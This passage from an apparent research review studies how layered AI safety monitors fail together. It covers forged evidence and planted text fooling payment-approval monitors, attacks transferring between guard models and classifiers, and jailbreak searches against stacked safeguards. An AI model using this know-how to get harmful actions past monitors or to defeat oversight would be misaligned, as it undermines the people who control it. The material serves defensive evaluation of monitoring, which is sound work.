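Take a judge that misses 10.5% of harmful actions, or 105 in every 1,000. The table uses the correlation Yang measured for the second judge and assumes that the other monitors are independent of the first:

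| Second monitor | Its miss rate | φ/φmax | Extra catches per 1,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another judge | 10.5% | 0.43 | 54 |
| Rule layer, average over Yang's collections | 13.4% | 0 | 91 |
| Rule layer, at its miss rate on the outside collection | 52.9% | 0 | 50 |
| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 0 | 15 |

The rule layer is a better choice than another judge when its rules cover the likely harms. When they don't, it adds slightly less than another judge, even if its misses are independent. The list of 50 patterns adds the least, no matter how different its mistakes are.

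*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) accounted for both accuracy and overlap by selecting language models one at a time according to how much new information each added about the correct answer. This produced strong gains, but they shrank as the group grew, because adding models can't remove the uncertainty from questions that are hard for all of them.

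## Monitors that read the same evidence

Suppose a company's AI agent proposes to pay a supplier, and three language models from different developers check the proposal against the invoice. If a fraudster has forged the invoice, the bank account in the proposal still matches the one on the invoice, so all three models approve the payment without any error in reasoning. A fourth model with different training would approve it too, because nothing it reads shows that the account is wrong.

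Shared evidence therefore causes joint misses that no choice of models can prevent. Suppose that 10% of frauds come with a forged invoice that fools every reader, and that a monitor with accurate evidence misses 5% of frauds, independently of the others. If three monitors all read the invoice, their joint miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05³, or 10.01%, and adding more readers of the invoice would never bring it below 10%. If instead one monitor reads the invoice, another the company's own record of the supplier, and a third the supplier's website, the forged invoice fools only the first, and the joint miss rate falls to 0.1 × 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.05³, or 0.036%.

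### Sets of monitors that may fail together

Researchers in distributed computing, who design systems of many cooperating computers, describe such failures by listing the sets of components that a single event could make fail together. Luca Zanolini applied this idea to AI monitors in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, the source of the forged-invoice example.

Take nine monitors, one for each combination of three model families and three records. Suppose an attacker can forge one record, which fools everyone who reads it, and also has a text that fools one model family. If the attacker picks record 1 and family A, five monitors fail:

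| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| Family B | fooled | correct | correct |
| Family C | fooled | correct | correct |

There are nine such sets, one for each combination of family and record. Any of them can defeat a majority vote, because five of the nine monitors would approve a fraud. Requiring six approvals would stop the fraud, but an attacker could then use the same five monitors to block a correct payment, which would get only four approvals.

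Giving some monitors more weight doesn't help. A weighted vote can stop every fraud and pass every correct payment only if each of the nine sets holds less than half of the total weight. Each monitor belongs to five of the nine sets, so the sets hold an average of five-ninths of the weight, and at least one must hold more than half.

A rule that uses the list itself does work. It approves a payment unless all the approving monitors fit inside one of the listed sets. They always do when the payment is fraudulent, so the rule never approves a fraud. When a correct payment is under attack, the four remaining monitors cover two families and two records. No single family and record together contain all four, so the rule approves the payment.

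### How twelve payment monitors failed

Zanolini tested whether real monitors fail in this pattern, using four small open models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) and three sources of evidence: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the accounting system, and the supplier's web portal. Each of the twelve monitors read one source and the agent's justification, a short note attached to the payment. The attacks either tampered with a source or put persuasive text in the justification, and each tried to get a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one refused. An attack's fail-together set was the group of monitors it fooled on at least half of its payments.

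A pilot listed false approvals and false refusals together, and two of the sets in that list covered all twelve monitors. Under the theory from the nine-monitor example, no rule can be reliable in that case. But both sets came from attacks that blocked correct payments, so Zanolini separated the two kinds of error and fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before running a second experiment on new payments.

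In 99.9% of 3,120 attempted frauds, any monitors that wrongly approved the payment had all read the same source. Trying to persuade monitors through the justification rarely worked. No text made its target model approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to tune that text.

False refusals spread across model families because planted text in the justification reached every monitor and some models followed it. All 38 texts aimed at one or two families made Ministral refuse at least half of the correct payments, whichever family they were written for. Seventeen of them did the same to Qwen, 9 to Llama and none to Gemma, counting each family's three monitors together. When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, refusals fell to within five percentage points of their normal rate.

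Across all pairs of monitors, sharing a source predicted failing together under attack well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Sharing a model family had a correlation of only 0.01 with failing together. The correlation between two monitors' errors on ordinary payments (φ) was no better a predictor, at −0.11, partly because the monitors made so few of those errors. A developer who had measured φ only without attacks would have learned almost nothing about which monitors an attacker could fool together.

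Zanolini then gave some of the pilot's payments to larger models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were wrong only when someone had altered the record they were reading. Gemini 4 Argon made the same errors and also wrongly refused one payment because of a planted notice. These three models still accepted forged evidence, then, but mostly ignored planted instructions. But texts written to fool the small models made DeepSeek-V3.2 refuse 45% of the correct payments they targeted, compared with 29% for the small Qwen model, so larger models are not always more resistant to planted instructions.

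Most of these attacks were written for other models, so they are a weak test of the strongest models. Zanolini also had DeepSeek write texts to attack Opus, and none of 640 verdicts changed. When Llama wrote the texts, 11 of 320 verdicts changed, all to refusals of correct payments. The whole search cost only about $76, so a determined attacker might do better.

### Counting sources instead of votes

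These results suggest approving a payment only if the approving monitors read at least two different sources. A forged source can lead every monitor that reads it to approve a fraudulent payment, but those approvals still count as one source.

Voting can't deal with both kinds of attack. A forged source wins four of the twelve votes, so a vote needs a threshold of at least five. But some planted texts made eight to ten monitors refuse, leaving as few as two approvals for a correct payment. Two approvals are enough for the two-source rule if they come from different sources. Zanolini compared the rules on attacks that had played no part in tuning them:

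| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Best weighted vote | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 33% |
| Majority approves | 57% |
| All 12 approve | 99% |

Every rule in the table approved at most 0.1% of frauds. Nearly all of the correct payments were under attack, so the right-hand column shows how easily an attacker can block payments. Its figures would be much too high for ordinary business. Against the attack that was worst for each rule, the two-source rule blocked 10% of correct payments, the weighted vote blocked 60%, and the majority vote blocked all of them.

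The advantage over the best vote shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points when Zanolini tested the rules on attacks aimed at a model family left out of the tuning. This was mostly below the 5 points that Zanolini had set in advance as a meaningful difference. The two-source rule also lets a fraudulent payment through if one monitor approves it by mistake while another source is forged. Requiring two approvers from outside any one source prevents this, but raises the share of correct payments blocked to 13.2%.

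With Opus and Astra, the rule had no advantage over requiring two votes out of three, because planted text didn't make them refuse. Requiring approval from all three sources still blocked 31% of correct payments, because one altered record was enough to cause a refusal. Opus also refused 30% of correct payments when a line in the invoice e-mail suggested tampering, while the other three large models tested refused none. A two-source rule keeps these refusals from blocking payments too, because only the monitors that read the suspicious e-mail refuse.

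### The attack that defeated every possible rule

The two-source rule did well on average, but the twelve monitors failed Zanolini's worst-case test, which required that no combination of one forged source and one planted text could fool them all. One text aimed at Gemma made ten monitors refuse correct payments. The two that still approved them, a Qwen and a Gemma monitor, both read the invoice, so one forged source could fool both.

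A forged invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraud while the other ten correctly refused it. The verdicts would then be identical in both situations, but the correct decision would be to pay in one and refuse in the other. No way of weighing the votes can get both right. Zanolini therefore reports the worst-case claim for these twelve monitors as a negative result.

Adding a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compared the payment's fields with the accounting record, fixed the problem for every attack in the experiment. Planted text can't influence this monitor, although a forged record can. Under the attack that had broken the system, the rule engine still approved the correct payment, so the approvals now came from two sources. With thirteen monitors, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

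The rule layer in Yang's study was useful because it missed different actions than the language-model judges did. Here the rule engine also matters because it is a second source that keeps approving. In an ordinary vote, a majority of misled language models would outvote it.

An attacker who can forge one record and also persuade every language model could still block correct payments. Withstanding that attack takes three monitors that can't be persuaded, each with an independent record. Zanolini concedes that if all three sources were structured records, three rule engines would be enough for this task. But an invoice e-mail has to be read before rules can be applied to it, and a rule engine can't judge whether a contract clause is acceptable.

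### Probes beside text classifiers

Monitors can also use different kinds of evidence about the same conversation. A text classifier reads the words, while a probe reads the watched model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this difference helps on about 7,000 attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

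The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of their scores worked substantially better than either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested it on, which inflates the results. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

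The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were also less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. Jha showed with code monitors that low correlation can just mean that one monitor is poor. That is unlikely here, because the probe was more accurate than the smaller of the two text classifiers. The probe probably picks up something that the text classifiers don't. However, Cunningham and colleagues didn't report how many attacks both monitors missed, so we don't know what fraction of attacks would get past a stack that stops when either monitor raises an alarm.

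The two monitors may also fail for some of the same reasons. Their training conversations came from the same source, and another text classifier labeled the probe's training data. During development, bugs in the surrounding software sometimes let attacks through. Such a bug can disable a probe and a text classifier at once, even though they work differently.

Anthropic's deployed version is a cascade. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Like other cascades, it loses some of the benefit of having two monitors but costs much less to run. Kramár and colleagues made a similar trade at Google DeepMind. Their cascade of a probe and a language-model judge cost about a fiftieth as much as the judge alone.

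Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's new system, compared with five in 569,000 against an earlier cascade of two text classifiers. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find one or two, so these counts can't establish that the probe made the system safer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the probe and the text classifier complementary, and the experiment on averaged scores supports this better than the vulnerability counts do. The paper also describes a model's activations as much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output, but only attacks aimed at the probe can test that claim.

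Probes can help most when the text contains no evidence of a problem. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, found that they beat every text monitor that saw only the model's actions. They also worked in settings designed to make text monitors fail. But these probes can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs. If a forged invoice has deceived the paying agent, the agent isn't lying when it says the payment is correct, so a probe has no deception to detect, and exposing the fraud would require a second record.

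### People who see the AI's verdict first

Human reviewers have knowledge that AI monitors lack, but a reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first may simply follow it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and some of the best measurements come from medicine.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists check mammograms that either an AI system or another radiologist had already marked. Combining both kinds of first reader, the results for breasts with cancer were:

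| | Second reader missed the cancer | Second reader found it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader missed it | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| First reader found it | 13 | 303 | 316 |

The second readers missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had missed, but only 4% of those the first reader had found. There were 32 joint misses, compared with about 6 expected if the misses had been independent (φ = 0.61). Some of this correlation arises because faint tumors are hard for everyone to see. The second readers always saw the first reader's marks, so we can't tell from this study how much the marks contributed.

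The radiologists didn't trust the AI more than they trusted each other. The odds that a second reader corrected a given error were about twice as high when the AI had made it, and telling the second readers whether the AI or a radiologist had gone first also led to more corrections. But most of the additional corrections were to false alarms. The AI and the human first readers each missed about 16% of cancers on their own, yet after the second reading, 85% of cancers had been found when the AI went first and 91% when a radiologist did. Being more skeptical of an AI's alarms doesn't help a second reader find the cases the AI fails to flag.

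An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, separated the effect of the advice from case difficulty. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, and the researchers decided which suggestions would be wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time with a correct suggestion and 46% with an incorrect one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

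If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a very experienced radiologist reacts to it in this way, both would be wrong in about 5.5% of cases. Multiplying their overall error rates would give 2.1%. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists dropped a correct first judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, and good advice corrected a wrong judgment in 29. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the general public with people at the US Military Academy, participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are shares of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so they understate how often people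 follow wrong advice when they get it. The military study also left out the errors that matter most for a safety monitor, errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the AI didn't flag it.

The choice of participants also affects the results. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker for experts doing realistic work. People were also less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Similarly, refusing an action takes a reviewer more work than approving it if approval takes one click but refusal requires an investigation.

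If several people see the same AI output, their verdicts may also become more alike. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement) with the AI's help. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, agreement rose only slightly, and the change could have been due to chance. More agreement isn't necessarily bad, since good advice can lead everyone to the right answer. In the fracture study, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 cases, and they were right in 76 of them.

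What reviewers see can affect how much they depend on the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked factual claims in text written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of people working without it was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 claims where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Sending only those claims to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

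Showing reviewers the AI's search results and quotations, without its verdict, raised the figure again, to 91.3%. When reviewers also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. But as they gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work that reduced overreliance by asking people to decide before seeing the AI's advice. People who read only what the AI has found still can't correct for a source it never looked up.

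### When there is no second source

Payments are an unusually good case for separating evidence, because an invoice, an accounting record and a supplier's portal can each reveal the same wrong account number. Zanolini expects the results to carry over to refunds, changes of bank details and requests for access, but has tested only payments. Even with payments, two records that take their data from the same upstream system count as one source. If someone has hacked the account of the person requesting the payment, every record may match a payment that should never have been made.

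Open-ended work often has no independent record to check against. If an agent writes a program or a research report, the files, the summary and the explanation all come from that agent. One monitor could read the code and another the explanation, but a misbehaving agent could have shaped both. In most of the published designs that Zanolini reviewed, every monitor sees the agent's whole record of work. Only one design gives different monitors different outside sources.

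Sometimes a developer can create a second source of evidence, for example by running tests that the agent can't see or change. This takes deliberate effort that people reviewing an agent's work often don't make. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes without visible signs of failure. Many missed these mistakes while feeling highly confident, because they had run only generic checks or had never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault.

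## Attacks that get past several monitors

Apart from the payment frauds, most of the misses counted so far were on harmful cases that researchers had collected in advance. Attackers can instead look for cases that every monitor misses.

Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of the possible wordings of a harmful request, and their misses are independent. One wording in 10,000 gets past both, so if people picked wordings at random, the pair would stop 99.99% of these requests. But an attacker who can test wordings on copies of both monitors needs to find only one that works, and can then send it repeatedly. The joint miss rate on that attacker's requests is close to 100%. Independence still makes the search longer, because it takes about 10,000 tries on average to find a wording that beats both monitors, compared with about 100 for one monitor.

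Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this assumption fails when an opponent can see what the safeguards have in common and choose inputs accordingly.

Attackers often don't have a copy of the monitor they want to beat, but they can develop an attack on another model and try it on the monitor. The attack transfers if it works on both. If an attack beats the first of two monitors with probability s, and a share t of the successful attacks (the transfer rate) also beats the second, both monitors miss with probability s × t. When s is 80%, a transfer rate of 2% gives a joint miss rate of 1.6%, and a transfer rate of 80% gives 64%. Published transfer rates cover almost the whole range from 2% to 80%.

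### Why attacks transfer

The earliest evidence came from image classifiers. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) write that work from 2014 and 2015 established that slightly altered images can fool several classifiers, not just one. Their explanation is that models trained on similar data for similar goals learn similar mappings from inputs to answers, even if they represent the inputs differently internally. A change to the input can therefore harm two such models, while a change to one model's internal representation usually has no equivalent in the other.

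They proved this for a simple case. A model turns an input x into a list of H numbers, h(x), and computes its output as w · h(x), where w is a list of weights. A second model uses the same numbers after a rotation, with its weights adjusted so that the two models give the same output for every input, including altered ones. But adding a change d directly to the internal numbers shifts the first model's output by w · d and the second's by w · Qd, where Q describes the rotation. For a random rotation, the change that does the most damage to the first model is as likely to help the second as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the second is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first, or 1.2% when H is 4,096.

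Experiments mostly supported this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. Images altered to fool some copies fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal layers rarely worked on other copies, except sometimes at the first layer, where the copies had probably diverged least. Changes to language models' internal representations also mostly failed on other models.

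An outside attacker can normally change only what a monitor reads, and attacks of this kind can transfer to other models. Images are a less clear case. In many systems that accept them, an encoder converts the image into numbers for the language model, so Gupta and colleagues argue that an altered image acts on the language model like a change to its internals. This would explain why two earlier teams couldn't get image attacks to transfer between such systems. Text attacks on the same kind of system did transfer, but a single attack could succeed every time on one new system and never on another. Attacks seemed to work better on systems built on the same language model as the ones they were developed on.

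Similar internal representations also seem to help text attacks transfer. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 attack prompts on 20 chat models from three families. They called two models similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. A prompt's strength against one model was always a good predictor of its success against another when the two were very similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar.

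This could just mean that similar models have similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues also increased the similarity directly. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, but none of its answers to harmful ones. In all three pairs they tried, the models became more similar, and attacks that were strong against the imitator worked better on the model it imitated than before the training.

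This matters for monitors because developers often use one model to produce training data for another, as with Anthropic's probe and the Decider. But Angell and colleagues tested chat models, and a full answer carries much more information than a label, so the effect on monitors could be much smaller. They recommend putting separate classifiers around a model because safeguards trained into the model remain vulnerable to this kind of attack. Their reasoning, however, would also apply to two classifiers with similar representations.

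### Shared weaknesses in hardened classifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that training models to resist attacks can leave different models with the same remaining weaknesses. They studied classifiers hardened by training on attacked images, and purifiers, which are meant to clean an image before it goes to an ordinary classifier. The attacks could change each color value in an image by at most 4 steps out of 255.

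| Attack developed on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | The same classifier | 100% |
| Ordinary classifier | Ordinary classifiers with other architectures | 1.4% to 3.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier with the same architecture | 0.4% |
| Hardened classifiers | The same classifiers | 14.2% to 42.0% |
| Hardened classifiers | Hardened classifiers with other architectures | 1.4% to 13.6% |
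| One purifier | Eight other purifiers | 58.0% to 96.2% |

The hardened classifiers still resisted most transferred attacks, but they shared some weaknesses, since a transferred attack succeeded between 10% and 32% as often as one developed on the target itself. Sharing an architecture wasn't enough for attacks to transfer if only one of the two classifiers was hardened. Wang and colleagues also mapped the parts of each image where small changes affected the result. These maps overlapped between hardened classifiers but hardly at all between ordinary ones.

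Purifiers did far worse. An attack that ignored the purifiers succeeded against each one only 5% to 33% of the time. But one attack developed on a single purifier beat most of the others, even though some simply blurred the image and others rebuilt it with a generative model. The attacker probably benefited from having full access to the classifier, which all the purifiers shared. This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks developed on a simple filter succeeded only 7% to 16% of the time against four of the five purifiers that rebuilt the image.

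Transfer rates also depend on how much an attack is allowed to change the image. The best of seven attacks on ordinary classifiers had an average transfer rate of 14% under the stricter limit and 72% when it could make changes four times as large. A large enough change can make an image unrecognizable to any classifier, so a high transfer rate doesn't necessarily mean the models share a particular weakness.

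Most monitors are detectors, meaning that they flag suspicious inputs. Wang and colleagues left out detectors because they didn't expect the same effect there, but they didn't test that expectation. If developers harden several monitors against the same known attacks, the attacks that still work might be the same for all of them, but this is only a hypothesis.

### Transfer between guard models

Guard models are classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of another model. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks rarely transferred between four guards that check images together with text. The attacks made small changes to harmless images so that a guard would flag them as unsafe. These changes worked 76% to 86% of the time on the guard they were developed on, and 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the other three. Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer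 to the guards' different image encoders. That fits Gupta and colleagues' account, but nobody tested this explanation by giving two guards the same encoder.

These attacks caused false alarms. If any single alarm blocks a request, an attacker who wants to block harmless requests has to fool only one guard, so low transfer doesn't protect against this. Low transfer would help a lot against an attacker trying to get a harmful request through, because that attacker has to fool every guard. But the study doesn't show whether attacks that cause misses transfer equally badly.

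Results for text guards are mixed. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) attacked four small toxicity classifiers by swapping words, then tried the successful attacks on Llama Guard 2, a larger guard model from Meta. Between 1.8% and 14.6% of these attacks changed Llama Guard 2's verdict from correct to wrong, while attacks aimed directly at it succeeded 80% of the time. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the vulnerability is real but specific to each model.

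This conclusion understates the risk of misses. The two lowest transfer rates came from a collection of Wikipedia comments, where Llama Guard 2 recognized only about 6.5% of the toxic ones, so there were few correct verdicts on toxic comments that attacks could overturn. The transfer rates also combine misses with false alarms. On the other collection, which contains machine-written statements about minority groups, the overall rate was 8% to 15%, but the rate for toxic statements alone was 31% to 42%.

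*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports much higher figures. It tested attack prompts produced with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, against two Llama Guard models and two OpenAI moderation services. On average, each guard missed 82% of the prompts. Since each caught an average of 18%, the four together caught at most 72%, so at least 28% of the prompts got past all of them. These figures include any prompts that the guards would have missed without the attack, so they overstate what the attack itself achieved. One of OpenAI's services missed the most prompts, so sharing a model family with Llama 3.1 8B didn't determine which guard did worst.

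These results suggest that whether an attack transfers depends mainly on what it exploits. An attack tuned to the details of one model's encoder tends to fail on models with different encoders. An attack is more likely to transfer if it exploits something that several monitors learned in the same way, or if it makes the request look harmless, since every monitor receives the same request. None of these studies compared both kinds of attack on the same set of monitors, so this explanation is plausible but not established. A developer can't infer the transfer rate from who made the monitors or what architectures they use.

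### Three ways for two safeguards to fail together

Researchers can mean different things when they report that an attack beat two safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose measurements of false alarms appeared earlier, separate three quantities:

- **The same request gets past both.** The attacker develops a separate prompt for each safeguard, and the researchers record which harmful requests succeed against each.
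- **The same prompt gets past both.** Both safeguards judge identical text. The formula for the joint miss rate of two monitors needs this quantity.
- **An attack beats the assembled stack.** The attacker develops a prompt against all the safeguards running together, which is what a deployed system faces.

None of these can substitute for another. Suppose prompt A gets a request past the first safeguard but not the second, and prompt B gets the same request past the second but not the first. Each safeguard can be beaten on this request, but a third prompt that beats the whole stack may or may not exist. The stack can also behave differently from its parts, as it did in the false-alarm tests, because some safeguards change what later ones receive.

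Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on the seven safeguards used in those tests. The safeguards were a guard model with 8 billion parameters, a filter for improbable text, a filter for unusual tokens, two probes, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a method that votes over altered copies of the prompt. They protected two chatbots from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, both very small by current standards. An automated search tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests, and Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated it three times for each safeguard.

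### Comparing safeguards with no safeguard

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately on Vicuna, the pairs that didn't include the guard model had error correlations (φ) between 0.49 and 0.65. In the control described earlier, which repeated the same attack with no safeguard, the average φ between the three runs was 0.62. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore show about the same correlation as these pairs, so the correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

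Five of the 21 pairs were above 0.62, by at most 0.026. The three comparisons between runs without safeguards differed by up to 0.094, so no pair was distinguishable from the control. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the safeguards' shared failures come from anything they have in common. This isn't evidence that they fail independently, because independence would give a φ near zero.

Most of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard, the average φ for pairs without the guard model fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, which refuses harmful requests more readily, it fell 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. How difficult a request is depends partly on the chatbot, because a request counts as a success only if the chatbot gives a harmful answer.

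The control was much less reliable on Llama-2. The attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests without safeguards, compared with 74% on Vicuna, and φ between runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. When successes are rare, φ can change a lot if just a few requests switch from failure to success. Successes are also rare against good safeguards, so this method works worst for the stacks that developers most want to evaluate.

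The guard model on Vicuna is another case of strong dependence despite a small φ. Its highest φ with any other safeguard was 0.11, with the filter for improbable text. The guard missed 3% of attacks and the filter missed 72%, and at those miss rates φ can be at most about 0.11. Nearly every attack that got past the guard also got past the filter.

### The same prompts behind different safeguards

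To measure the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the 800 final prompts from one round of searches against Vicuna. The filter for improbable text and one of the probes blocked none of them, so their records were identical and φ was 1. When these two safeguards were attacked separately, their φ was 0.58. The two quantities can therefore differ widely for the same pair of safeguards.

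These two safeguards did nothing, so their φ of 1 doesn't suggest a shared weakness, as it normally would. Two others blocked only 7 and 30 of the prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

Attacks also appeared to transfer almost perfectly. Excluding the guard model, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time behind the safeguard they were developed against and 69.5% behind the others. This was again mainly because most of the safeguards barely affected the outcome, so an attack that worked on the chatbot worked behind any of them. A study of transfer should therefore also test the system without safeguards, or inactive safeguards will appear to share a weakness.

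A monitor helps a stack by stopping attacks that would otherwise succeed, so counting every prompt it blocks can overstate its value. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the chatbot refused nearly all of those anyway. The filter for unusual tokens blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded.

### Attacking the whole stack

For the third quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack and compared the result with a prediction from the separate tests. The prediction was the number of requests that got past every safeguard when each was attacked alone. They also tested a stack of six safeguards without the guard model, because the guard model blocked so many requests that it hid the effect of the others.

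| Chatbot and stack | Best single safeguard let through | Separate tests predicted | Assembled stack let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six safeguards | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Vicuna, all seven | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Llama-2, six safeguards | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama-2, all seven | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

The prediction was clearly too optimistic for both six-safeguard stacks. On Llama-2, the stack let through almost five times as much as predicted and did no better than its best single safeguard. Multiplying the six separate rates would have been even less accurate because, unlike these predictions, it doesn't take into account that the safeguards fail on the same requests. On Vicuna, multiplication gives 14%, a quarter of the true figure.

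Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards. Chance in the attack probably explains much of it. The search sometimes fails on a request that it would beat in another run, and the prediction counts a request only if six separate searches all succeed. With no safeguards on Vicuna, the attack succeeds on 74% of requests, and the φ between runs is 0.62. Two runs would therefore both succeed on

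0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

or 67% of requests. That is also what the separate tests predicted for the two probes, which blocked almost none of the attack prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked that pair together, it let through 75%, about the same as no safeguard. The prediction was wrong for this pair even though there was almost nothing to interact. Whatever the cause, separate tests made the stack look safer than it was.

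The other six safeguards added very little protection beyond the guard model. On Vicuna, the guard alone let through 9 of 300 attacks and the full stack let through 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full stack refused 83% of the harmless test prompts, while the guard alone refused 26%.

### A second kind of attack

The guard model looked strong partly because of the attack Alotaibi and Ahmed had used. They repeated the separate tests on Vicuna with a different method, in which another language model revised each prompt after reading the chatbot's reply. It had about a thirtieth as many tries per request, and the other six safeguards let through much less than before:

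| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard's miss rate rose to 19%, which was barely better than having no safeguard. The second method alone got 55 requests past the guard, the first alone got 6, and another 3 got through with either method. An attacker who used both would have succeeded in 64 of the 300 cases, or 21%. The first method tended to produce prompts that the guard recognized as attacks, whereas the second made the requests themselves look harmless.

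The effectiveness of other safeguards also depended heavily on the attack. The filter for improbable text stopped every prompt from one older method and none from the first search. One probe caught 89% of plain harmful requests to Vicuna but none of the prompts the search had developed against it.

The finding about pairs did hold under the second attack. Runs without safeguards had an average φ of 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded that, by 0.03. Two quite different attacks therefore gave no evidence that particular pairs of these safeguards shared a weakness. Both attacks used single messages to small, old chatbots, so the miss rates and correlations are unlikely to apply to current systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend reporting the attack and the target alongside any correlation between safeguards, because all of their measurements changed with one or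 the other.

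## Repeated attacks when one success is enough

For an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt works, the useful measure is success within k attempts, the share of targets on which at least one of k attacks succeeds. A target is one thing the attacker wants, such as the answer to a particular harmful request or a particular action by an agent. If every attempt on a target succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the other attempts, then

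success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

The formula is correct for a single target whose p stays fixed. But developers usually publish an average p over many targets, and putting that average into the formula gives too high a figure. Suppose that 10 of 100 targets are weak and 90 are strong:

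| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on weak targets | 41% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Success on strong targets | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Average over all targets | 5% | 19% | 67% |
| Formula with p = 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

Most early successes come from the weak targets. Once the attacker has broken these, more attempts on them don't raise the average, which can then rise only as fast as the attacker breaks the strong targets.

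The mathematics is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, with attempts in place of monitors. The chance that all k attempts fail is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over the targets, which is always at least as large as the value calculated from the average p. In the example, the outcomes of two attempts on the same target have a correlation (φ) of 0.30. Correlation between attempts helps the defender on average across targets, because the defence holds only when every attempt fails, whereas correlation between monitors' misses weakens a stack.

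Converting a success rate for many attempts back into a rate for one is also risky. Bengio and colleagues' success rate of about half within ten attempts corresponds to 7% per attempt only if all targets are equally hard. If some are harder than others, the average success rate for a single attempt must be higher.

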